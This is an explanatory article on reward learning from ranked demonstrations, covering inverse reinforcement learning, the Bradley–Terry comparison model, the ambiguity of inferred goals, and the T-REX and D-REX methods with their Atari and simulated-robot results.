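# Learning intentions from ranked behaviour, and when the learned reward extrapolates beyond the data

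## Demonstrations, rankings and learned rewards

Reward learning from rankings is a group of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from judgements about which attempts at a task were better than others. A program fits a numerical score to the judgements, and further training then searches for behaviour that scores highly. These methods can work even when all the attempts are poor. A ranking of five clumsy attempts by a robot still contains information about what makes one less clumsy than another, and if the score captures that difference correctly, the robot can learn to do better than it did in any of the five.

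Such methods exist because people often cannot write the score down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, the kerb, pedestrians and the choice of lane. Both could drive competently but doubted that they could state how much weight each factor should get. Sometimes people cannot demonstrate the behaviour either. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had swarms of robots in mind, for which an expert can hardly design a score or show the target behaviour but can often still rank what the robots do.

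### A robot that learns to run

A simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward as fast as it can without falling. Its *state* at each moment consists of the angles and speeds of its joints, its height, and its speed over the ground. The robot takes an *action*, here a set of torques at the joints, and the simulator's physics determines the next state, possibly with some randomness. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* is a number that measures how desirable each state is. The states, actions, physics and reward, together with a discount factor explained below, make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

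A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with or without the actions. Its *return* is the total reward along the way:

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% of its full value. For short recordings, researchers often set γ = 1, which removes the discount. Reinforcement learning is the search, mostly by trial and error, for a policy with the highest possible average return.

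In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward. Here, the learner is not given the *true reward*, which expresses what the person wants. Instead, it fits a *learned reward* to recordings of a *demonstrator*, who pursues the goal without achieving it perfectly, or to judgements on such recordings.

Much of the theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, measurable properties of a state:

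R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … = w · φ(s)

Because the return is a sum of rewards, the weights can be factored out, and the return equals the weights times the trajectory's feature totals, G = w · Φ. Suppose the hopping robot's reward depends on two features, metres gained and falls, with weights 1 and −2, and there is no discount. Attempt A covers 5 metres with one fall, so its return is 5 − 2 = 3. Attempt B covers 6 metres with two falls, so its return is 6 − 4 = 2, which makes A the better attempt even though B went further. The *feature difference*, A's totals minus B's, is (−1, −1), and multiplying it by the weights gives A's advantage of 1.

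Brown (2020) notes in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the linear form of the reward does not limit its expressiveness, since each feature may itself be a complicated non-linear function of the state. A neural network can compute the features, and only the final weighting has to be linear.

### Why imitation tends to stop at the demonstrator's level

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy on recorded pairs of state and action to make the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible. It does not distinguish good actions from bad ones, so the policy learns both. Small errors can also compound, because a slight mistake takes the robot into states that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make a larger one.

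In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) compared cloned policies with their mediocre demonstrators on two simulated robots and seven Atari video games. The cloned policy scored below the average demonstration on six of the nine tasks. In the racing game Enduro, for instance, it scored 83.4, while the demonstrations averaged 85.5 and the best scored 134. It beat the average on Pong and Seaquest, and it beat the best demonstration on Q\*bert, though its scores on that game varied widely.

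Cloning can do better than its sources when their mistakes differ. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a model that reproduces the mixture of its sources exactly earns the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed what the best of them earns. Low-temperature sampling can get past this limit. The model then nearly always picks the action it rates most probable, which works like a majority vote among the sources. A chess model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500 this way. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to less diverse data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a similar effect with invented facts. A model trained on 100 simulated experts, each correct on only about 20% of the facts, was correct on more than 80%.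 The simulated experts erred independently, however, and the researchers note that real non-experts often share misconceptions. Voting may therefore remove the robot's stumbles if they happen at a different place in each attempt, but it would preserve an error common to every attempt, such as leaning too far forward.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the demonstrator's purpose instead of copying their actions. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as finding the reward for which given behaviour is optimal. The learner can then optimise that reward, even in states the demonstrator never visited. In principle, this could let the learner avoid the demonstrator's mistakes, but the usual methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations are optimal or nearly so. If the demonstrator falls every few metres, these methods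 infer a reward that penalises falling only lightly.

The algorithm of Abbeel and Ng makes the tie to the demonstrator exact. They assume an expert who is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a linear reward. The program looks for weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin drops below a small number ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then has almost the same expected feature totals as the expert. Since the return is weights times totals, it also has almost the same return, whatever the true weights are (as long as their absolute values sum to at most 1):

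|w · Φ(learner) − w · Φ(expert)| ≤ ε

Abbeel and Ng wanted to guarantee that the learner does about as well as the expert, even if the program never recovers the true reward. But the inequality limits the difference in both directions, so a learner that matches the expert's totals this closely cannot do much better than the expert either.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced the ranking method T-REX. The paper contrasts standard inverse reinforcement learning, which seeks a reward that "justifies" the demonstrations, with learning from a ranking, which seeks a reward that "explains" why some demonstrations are better than others. A reward of the second kind can rate even the best demonstration as poor.

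Imitation can sometimes exceed the demonstrator. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) gives an algorithm that may produce a policy substantially better than the expert's, but it requires prior knowledge of which features are good and which are bad. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a classifier can hardly tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. In the nine-task comparison by Brown, Goo and Niekum, GAIL scored 2,700 on the one-legged robot, where the best demonstration scored 1,168, but it did not beat the best demonstration on any of the other eight tasks. Imitation therefore usually ends up at the demonstrator's level, though no theorem limits all imitation methods to that level.

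### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A *comparison* is a label that says one trajectory is better than another, and a *ranking* is a consistent set of such labels. A ranking of twelve attempts contains 66 comparisons. The judge needs to recognise good behaviour but need not be able to produce it. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward for a backflip, but in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. They asked for comparisons because they found that people could give them consistently much more easily than scores. The judges watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and could prefer either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them.

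To learn from such labels a program needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that the judge prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp G(A) / (exp G(A) + exp G(B))

where G is the return. For the two attempts above, with returns of 3 and 2, this gives e³ / (e³ + e²) = 20.1 / 27.5, or about 73%. Only the difference between the returns matters, and returns of 103 and 102 would give the same 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 5 more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

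To fit the reward, the program starts from a guess, computes the probability that this guess gives to each label the judge chose, and adjusts the reward to raise those probabilities. It does this by minimising the sum of −log P over all the comparisons. The weights in the example give a loss of 0.31 if the judge prefers A and 1.31 if the judge prefers B. In the second case, fitting moves the weights towards a smaller penalty for falls or a larger reward for distance.

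The model simplifies human judgement. It implies that people make almost no errors when one trajectory is far better, but tired or careless people still do. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. The formula also adds up rewards without discounting, which assumes that the judge does not care when in a clip something happens. Each label applies to a whole segment of behaviour, while the policy usually trains on a reward for each step. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that this mismatch severely impairs the learner's ability to identify which steps deserve credit. They obtained better results on simulated robots by updating the policy from whole segments.

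### Three meanings of extrapolation

Researchers use "extrapolation" for three achievements that are easy to confuse. One concerns the learned reward alone: it correctly ranks trajectories outside the range of the training data, in particular trajectories better than any in the data. Experimenters check this by plotting the learned return against the true return for held-out trajectories.

The other two concern the policy that results from optimising the learned reward. Brown and colleagues define both formally in their paper on automatically ranked demonstrations. A policy extrapolates beyond the demonstrator if its expected return under the true reward exceeds the *average* return of the demonstrations, and beyond the best demonstration if it exceeds the *highest* return among them. The second test is rather severe because it compares the policy's average performance with a single trajectory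 that may have been lucky.

Beating the average demonstration means less when the demonstrations vary widely in quality. In the T-REX experiments, the demonstrations came from a program at successive stages of training, so the early ones were very weak. On Space Invaders, the demonstrations averaged 333 points and the best scored 600. GAIL scored 370, which is better than the average demonstration but much worse than the best.

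A policy can also perform well when the learned reward does not rank trajectories well. On Q\*bert, Brown and colleagues found that the reward learned by T-REX predicted the true scores of unseen trajectories poorly, yet the policy trained on it averaged about 32,000 points, against 800 for the best demonstration. It scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which happens in none of the demonstrations. A reward can rank every held-out recording correctly and still yield a poor policy if the optimiser fails to find good behaviour or finds behaviour unlike any of the recordings. All three checks require the true reward. In video games this is the score, which experimenters can hide from the learner and consult afterwards, but the tasks for which people want these methods provide no true reward.

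### From live judges to ranked recordings

Researchers began combining rankings with reinforcement learning around 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a robot demonstrate a candidate policy, asked an expert to rank it against others, fitted an estimate of the return to the rankings and used the estimate to build new candidates. They repeated this cycle until the behaviour was satisfactory. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) was a first step towards joining the separate fields of preference learning and reinforcement learning, and Wirth, Akrour and colleagues reviewed the combined field in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017). Most early systems relied on hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues replaced these with neural networks, and with 700 human comparisons per task they nearly matched ordinary reinforcement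 learning on simulated robots. Their judges kept comparing behaviour while the policy trained. When the experimenters collected comparisons only at the start, one Pong player learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Two 2019 papers by Brown and colleagues nevertheless removed the live judge. T-REX learns from recordings that someone has ranked beforehand, and its successor D-REX produces its own ranking by adding increasing amounts of noise to a cloned policy. In both, the learned reward has to guide the policy through behaviour that no judge has compared.

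## What a ranking reveals that a demonstrator's actions do not

In inverse reinforcement learning, many different rewards explain the same behaviour, and more recordings of the same task do not remove this ambiguity. The simplest such reward is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses this example to explain why a program needs a further criterion for choosing among the rewards that fit.

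### Many goals fit the same actions

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. A later formula for this set appears in Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*. If the reward depends on both state and action, every member of the set has the form

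R(s, a) = V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a)

where s′ is the next state and E averages over the states to which the action may lead. V is a function of the state. Along a trajectory its terms cancel except at the start, so V has no influence on which behaviour is best. The last term, ζ, is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for all others. It measures how much worse each rejected action is, and the demonstrator's actions give no information about its size. A driver who never runs a red light and never takes the scenic route gives no sign of which would be worse. Setting both V and ζ to zero gives the all-zero reward.

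Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change any decisions, and adding a constant to the reward at every step usually doesn't either. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh call such ambiguity representational and regard it as unavoidable but superficial. They call the rest experimental, because a learner can remove it by watching the same agent in well-chosen environments. For instance, if roadworks close the driver's usual route, the detour shows the driver's second choice. But this method assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment.

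### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

When a demonstrator may err, the learner has to infer both the goal and how the demonstrator pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent the second unknown as a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and that contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A planner and a reward together explain the demonstrator if the planner returns the observed policy when given that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy, every reward is part of some such explanation. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy.

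Suppose someone steers the hopping robot and it falls every few metres. The person may want distance and dislike falls but be clumsy, or may enjoy the falls and time them perfectly. Both explanations predict the next fall equally well. Unlike the ambiguity that Amin and Singh studied, this one can persist no matter how many environments the learner observes.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not identify what they want, and most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about why. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. One very short explanation combines the all-zero reward with a planner that ignores rewards. Another combines a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. Both need little more than a description of the policy, which any explanation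 must contain in some form. For every sensible explanation, there is also another of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite and systematically fails to get it.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones because it has to include the strength of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for goods, and seem to shift it more for chocolate than for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture with qualitative support. Program length also depends on the programming language, so the result covers only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. The explanation with the reward's sign reversed does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity cannot determine even the sign of the reward.

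In Armstrong and Mindermann's less artificial example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and with the shared cards she has a full house that only four tens can beat. She might call because she wants money and has worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold the other two tens, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and takes his confident play as a sign that he holds them. Her call is reasonable under both rewards, even though one is the exact negative of the other. One could try to tell them apart by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret such behaviour already rely on shared beliefs about which motives and errors are likely. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody can deduce them from observation alone.

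Paul Christiano makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, except in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person, mistakes included. Christiano says the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", because any improvement on the demonstrator has to come from the part of the model that classifies some behaviour as mistaken.

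### What the order of outcomes adds

A ranking gives the learner information that the demonstrator's actions don't contain. Brown and colleagues show this with a single decision that has three possible outcomes (their Proposition 1). Suppose the outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 0, and the demonstrator always chooses the first. A reward fitted only to those choices may score the outcomes 1, 0 and 0, which explains every choice the demonstrator makes. But if the first outcome becomes unavailable, the learner has no reason to prefer the outcome worth 9 to the one worth 0, and a random choice between them earns 4.5 on average. If someone ranks all three outcomes, any reward that is consistent with the ranking must score the second above the third.

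A ranking does not determine how far apart the scores are, though. Scores of 10, 1 and 0 also fit the ranking, and the gaps matter when an action's outcome is uncertain. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a choice between a safe action that yields 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, a judge who never errs ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so no number of error-free comparisons between these outcomes can show which action is better.

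Under the Bradley–Terry model, the missing distances can be inferred from the judge's inconsistency, because a smaller gap produces more contrary labels. This is of little practical help in this example, because the judge would prefer the safe result to the win only about once in 8,000 labels if the win is worth 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. Comparisons between outcomes of similar value would be more informative, but the inferred distances would then depend heavily on exactly how the model assumes people err.

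Poiani and colleagues obtain information about distances in a different way. Their learner watches an optimal expert and less skilled ones, as a racing team might watch a professional and several amateurs. It also knows an upper limit ξ on how much return each less skilled expert loses compared with the optimal one. In their two-state example, the optimal expert takes action A₁ where the less skilled one takes A₂. The optimal expert's choice implies that r(A₁) is at least r(A₂), and the limit implies that the difference is at most ξ.

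If the three outcomes above are rescaled to 1, 0.9 and 0, and someone who picks the second is known to lose at most 0.1, the scores 1, 0 and 0 are no longer possible. In the earlier formula, the weaker expert gives an upper bound on ζ only for actions that they take and the optimal expert does not. The set of possible rewards therefore shrinks most when the weaker experts behave very differently from the best and still lose little, and it does not shrink at all when an amateur copies the professional. The method requires an optimal expert and known limits on the weaker experts' losses, although *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for an optimal expert under further conditions.

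### Each comparison cuts the space of weights

With a linear reward, the effect of a comparison has a simple geometry. If a judge prefers A to B, and the label is correct, the true weights satisfy

w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

The weights that satisfy this inequality form a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The boundary is a line with two features and a plane with three. Each comparison rules out the weights on the other side. Doubling the weights changes no ranking, so one can keep them within a ball of radius 1 and measure the remaining ambiguity by the volume left.

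For the hopping robot, preferring attempt A (5 metres, one fall) to attempt B (6 metres, two falls) implies −w₁ − w₂ > 0. A third attempt, C, covers 8 metres with two falls. Its true return is 8 − 4 = 4, so it ranks above A, whose return is 3. C's totals minus A's are (3, 1), so this second comparison implies 3w₁ + w₂ > 0. Both inequalities hold only if distance has a positive weight and a fall cancels out between one and three metres of distance. The true figure is two metres. The two comparisons leave about 7% of the disc of possible weights, and they exclude the all-zero reward, which would make every attempt equal.

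Brown and colleagues use this geometry to prove that a ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowledge of the best policy alone (Proposition 2). Knowing the best policy means knowing that it is at least as good as every other. A full ranking contains those comparisons as well as the comparisons among the rest, and each additional comparison can shrink the region of possible rewards but never enlarge it. However, the two regions may be equal in size, and the proposition applies to a ranking that includes the optimal policy. A ranking of five clumsy attempts does not include it, and may well leave more ambiguity than one perfect demonstrator would.

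How many comparisons does it take? If each one removes half of the wrong weights that remain, then k comparisons leave a fraction 1/2ᵏ, and to remove x% takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

This is Corollary 1. For 99% the formula gives log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6, so about seven random cuts are enough, and ten remove 99.9%.

The halving is an approximation that increasingly overstates how much each new cut removes. The proof assumes that the wrong weights are spread evenly over the possible comparisons, so that each is equally easy to refute. But weights close to the true ones disagree with them on very few pairs, so they survive the first cuts. With two features, k cuts in uniformly random directions leave, on average, exactly 1/(k + 1) of the disc. Seven cuts therefore leave an eighth, and reaching 1% takes 99. With many features the halving lasts longer, but the remaining volume is then a poor measure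 of how much has been learned about the weights. Seven comparisons among 100 features leave at least 93 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting any of the seven.

Real comparisons come from behaviour that someone happened to record, so they are not random cuts through the space of reward weights either. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random cuts is infeasible in practice. A ranking of twelve attempts gives 66 comparisons, but the 11 between neighbours imply the other 55, because weights that score the first attempt above the second and the second above the third must also score the first above the third. Attempts by one demonstrator also tend to differ in the same few ways. If the better attempts always go further and last longer, the cuts fall in similar directions, and a reward for duration alone fits every comparison. Brown and colleagues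 use noise in D-REX partly to get more varied comparisons.

### The judge's errors replace the demonstrator's

A learner that uses rankings does not need a model of the demonstrator's errors. The attempts can come from a beginner, a random program or a saboteur, because the label depends on what happened and not on why. This answers part of Christiano's objection, since the judge marks which behaviour is worse and the learner does not have to infer it from a theory of mistakes.

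But choosing a label is also an action, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it. A judge who wants the opposite of what their labels suggest, but always picks the attempt they like less, would give the same labels. The Bradley–Terry model excludes this by assuming that the judge picks the better attempt more than half the time. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but it is far weaker than a full account of how a person steers a robot, and it is plausible for many tasks that people judge better than they perform.

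Random errors do limited damage if labels are plentiful. If a judge picks the better attempt 70% of the time, the majority of 25 independent labels for the same pair will be correct about 98% of the time. Systematic errors do not average out, because a judge who watches the robot's speed and overlooks its scraping foot will make the same mistake on every such pair. If the program rejects all weights that contradict a label, one wrong label can discard the true weights. The Bradley–Terry model only makes those weights less probable, which gives some protection against occasional mistakes but not against a consistent bias.

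### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

A judge may also apply a different standard from the one the program assumes. The usual model assumes that judges compare the total reward within each clip, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. In their example, a walker loses 1 point per step until reaching a goal. If the walker approaches the goal in one two-step clip and moves away from it in another, both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts a 50–50 split. Most people would presumably prefer the first clip.

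Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of optimal decisions. Let V\*(s) be the highest return obtainable from state s onwards. If actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

Suppose both clips start five steps from the goal, where V\* is −5. The walker who approaches the goal ends three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The walker who retreats ends seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If regret replaces return in the Bradley–Terry formula, the clip of the approaching walker has a 98% chance of being preferred. When outcomes depend on chance, the full definition of regret also removes the effect of luck, so a poor bet still counts as a poor decision in a clip where it wins.

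Knox and colleagues tested which standard people use by collecting labels from online workers for a simulated delivery task on a grid of roads. Regret predicted the labels better than partial return (summed reward) did, and rewards learned using regret tended to produce better policies. One task cannot establish how people judge in general, but the result is evidence against assuming that they judge by partial return.

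The choice also affects what can be learned from comparisons in principle. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based labels on every possible pair of clips always determine a reward with the correct optimal policies. Whatever the exact shape of the error curve, the proof requires only that the clip with less regret wins more than half the time and that clips with equal regret split evenly. Labels based on partial return do not guarantee this, as the gamble showed. They also fail in a second way, even when they are noisy. Adding 2 points to every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but it turns the walker's −1 per step into +1, and the best policy is then to stay away from the goal forever. Adding a constant is therefore harmless only if the agent cannot influence how long the task lasts.

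The regret model has the drawback of assuming that judges can recognise optimal behaviour. This is less plausible for tasks in which they lack expertise, including those where people most want a learner to surpass them. The two models agree when actions have deterministic outcomes and the judge compares attempts that begin in the same state and run to the end. V\*(start) is then the same for both attempts and V\*(end) is zero, so the choice between the models matters mainly for short clips.

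*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return. The program then learns the *optimal advantage*, which scores the best action in each state at zero and every other action below zero. An exact copy of this score still leads to optimal behaviour in the same environment, because only the best actions score zero. It may mislead the learner in other environments, because it depends on what was achievable in the one the judge saw. For example, if a bridge closes, taking the road to it keeps its old score even though the road no longer leads anywhere.

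### When judges disagree

One person's ranking is consistent by definition, but labels pooled from several people may not be. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers to one question. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in two thirds of the labels. Three consistent judges can produce this cycle if one ranks the answers 1-2-3, another 2-3-1 and the last 3-1-2.

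No single reward fits such labels. In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds preference corresponds to a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always sum to zero. Even with more labels from the same people, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the learned reward predicts a tie in each comparison, although most judges agree on which answer is better.

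More detailed features can make the fit worse. Dong and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of the fitting error splits into two terms. The first measures differences between answers that are missing from the features, and it falls as the features become richer. The second measures disagreement that no single score can represent, and it tends to grow as more answers become distinguishable. On joke ratings, sushi rankings and human evaluations of chatbot dialogues, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Pooling judgments avoids majority cycles when the judges share one goal and differ only through random error, because the majority on every pair then agrees with that goal.

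## How T-REX and D-REX learn a reward from ranked trajectories

T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, has to learn both the features and their weights, whereas the half-space argument assumes the features are known. Brown and colleagues designed it in 2019 for simulated robots and Atari video games, where a state is little more than the picture on the screen. T-REX receives a set of recordings, often about a dozen, ranked from worst to best. The recordings contain no actions, so videos of someone playing are enough.

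### From a ranking to a policy

T-REX first trains a neural network that takes a state and predicts its reward. Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, far too few to train the network on pixels, so T-REX compares short segments of the recordings. It picks two recordings at random, cuts a segment of equal length from each, and labels the segment from the higher-ranked recording as the better one. Brown and colleagues used 6,000 pairs of segments, each 50 to 100 observations long, for most of the games, and 5,000 pairs of 50-step segments for the robots.

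The network scores every state in both segments, and the program adds up the scores for each segment. It puts the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula as returns and adjusts the network to make the labels more probable.

Many of the segment labels are wrong, because each label depends only on the ranks of the two games the segments come from. The best game may include a stretch in which the player loses a life, and the worst may include a lucky streak. The method relies on good moments being more frequent in good games, so that the errors largely cancel over thousands of pairs. The network can then learn which moments matter, even though the person who ranked the games never marked any.

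The second stage is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the fixed reward network's output in place of the game score. Brown and colleagues used a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and ran it for 50 million frames of each game. Learning the reward takes little compute because it requires no policy. T-REX therefore solves only one reinforcement learning problem, whereas Abbeel and Ng's program solves one each time it revises the weights.

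### Help that does not come from the ranking

In the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues trained the policy on the network's output plus a control penalty, a standard term that lowers the reward when the robot uses large torques. The penalty is part of the simulator's own reward, so the learner had some information about the true reward that did not come from the rankings. They checked that the penalty alone does not make a robot move forward.

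In the games, the program helped the network learn by never letting the segment from the better game start earlier than the segment from the worse one. This avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the opening of a good one, but it also encourages the network to give higher rewards to states that occur later in a game. That is useful in Breakout, where progress means fewer bricks, and less useful in a game that can continue for a long time without anyone winning.

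The program also mapped each predicted reward to the range from 0 to 1 before passing it to PPO. Since no step can have a negative reward, surviving longer always increases a policy's total reward. On the racing game Enduro, using short segments did not produce a policy that scored any points, so the researchers switched to whole games with most frames removed. Someone without access to the true score could not easily have known that this change was necessary.

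Brown and colleagues blanked out the on-screen score and number of remaining lives, along with items such as the oxygen meter in the submarine game Seaquest, because the network might otherwise have learned to read the score.

### The results of 2019

The demonstrations for each game were 12 complete episodes played by a PPO agent at successive stages of its training. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The last two columns of the table are from a separate test that used labels from crowd workers.

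| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, correct ranking | T-REX, crowd labels | Crowd labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

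Each T-REX score is the best of three training runs, averaged over 30 games. The scores therefore show what the method can reach, but a user who cannot see the true score would not know which run to keep. An earlier system, which combined demonstrations with 3,400 labels collected during training, beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games. However, its target was harder, because its demonstrations scored on average 38 times higher than those given to T-REX.

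On the simulated robots, the demonstrations were again recordings of a PPO agent in training, and Brown and colleagues kept only the worst. From the nine worst recordings of the one-legged Hopper, the best of which covered a distance of 3.7, T-REX learned a policy that covered 15.1. PPO with the true reward reached 15.9. On the two-legged HalfCheetah, T-REX increased the distance from 12.5 to 46.9 with the worst set of recordings and from 89.9 to 143.4 with the best set. The policy learned from the worst set crawled like the cheetah in the recordings, but faster. T-REX failed on the four-legged Ant. When the best demonstration covered 54.6, its policy covered 7.3, while a cloned policy covered 26.6.

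### Predicted against true return

Brown and colleagues tested whether the reward itself extrapolates by plotting learned return against true return for many trajectories, including some much better than any demonstration. If the points keep rising beyond the best demonstration, the learned reward correctly ranks behaviour better than any it had labels for. The points need not lie on a straight line, because only their order matters.

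The points rose steadily for Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the frame with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact, although no demonstration had cleared the screen. The demonstrations contained screens with many aliens and with fewer, and the network extrapolated the trend to zero aliens.

The correlation was weaker for Pong, Q\*bert and Hero, and, among the robots, for the Ant. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly wins. The policy scored −2, which beat the best demonstration but meant that it still lost by two points on average. Hero is a maze game in which the player blows up walls, rescues people and destroys enemies. Brown and colleagues attribute the policy's score of 0 there to the game's complexity and to poor extrapolation.

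A test with recordings of human novices fits that explanation. T-REX beat the best human game in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It did worse than the best novice in two maze games with several objectives, scoring 0 against 2,600 in Montezuma's Revenge and 551 against 1,360 in Ms Pacman. Either the reward or the search could be at fault, because even with a correct reward, PPO may never find the long sequence of moves that earns it.

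### Wrong labels, crowd workers and rankings by time

Rankings by real people contain mistakes. To measure their effect, Brown and colleagues took the nine worst Hopper recordings and repeatedly swapped random neighbours in the ranking. Performance held up until about 15% of the pairs, or roughly five of the 36, were in the wrong order. This test is fairly mild because swapping neighbours mostly reverses pairs that are close in quality, where a mistake does the least harm, and random swaps do not imitate a judge's consistent bias.

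For the Atari games, the researchers also hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of videos, shown side by side with a brief description of the game's goal. Six workers judged each pair. The researchers kept the majority label and dropped pairs with a tie or a majority for "not sure", which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs. These labels were 63–88% accurate according to the paper's main text, but the appendix lists 58.6% for Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

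Label accuracy does not explain which five. Beam Rider's labels were right only 63% of the time, yet the policy scored slightly higher than with the correct ranking. Pong's labels were right 80% of the time, but its score fell from −2 to −13. The Beam Rider result therefore doesn't show that rankings with a third of the pairs wrong are generally good enough. A policy can apparently do well in that game without much information from the labels, and a later experiment confirmed this.

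T-REX can also work without a judge to rank the recordings. Brown and colleagues ranked the robot recordings by when the PPO agent had produced them, assuming that a learner improves with practice. On most tasks, the resulting policies were about as good as those learned from the correct ranking. On HalfCheetah, they covered distances of 51, 55 and 155 with the three sets of recordings, compared with 47, 62 and 143 with the correct ranking. However, the PPO agent was training on the true reward, so its progress reflected that reward. A person's practice sessions would serve the same purpose only if the person was getting better at the task, rather than bolder or more tired.

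### D-REX makes its own ranking

Demonstrations are often unranked or too similar to rank. For these cases, Brown and colleagues introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which deliberately makes a demonstrator's behaviour worse to produce a ranking. The same paper gives a sufficient condition for outperforming a demonstrator.

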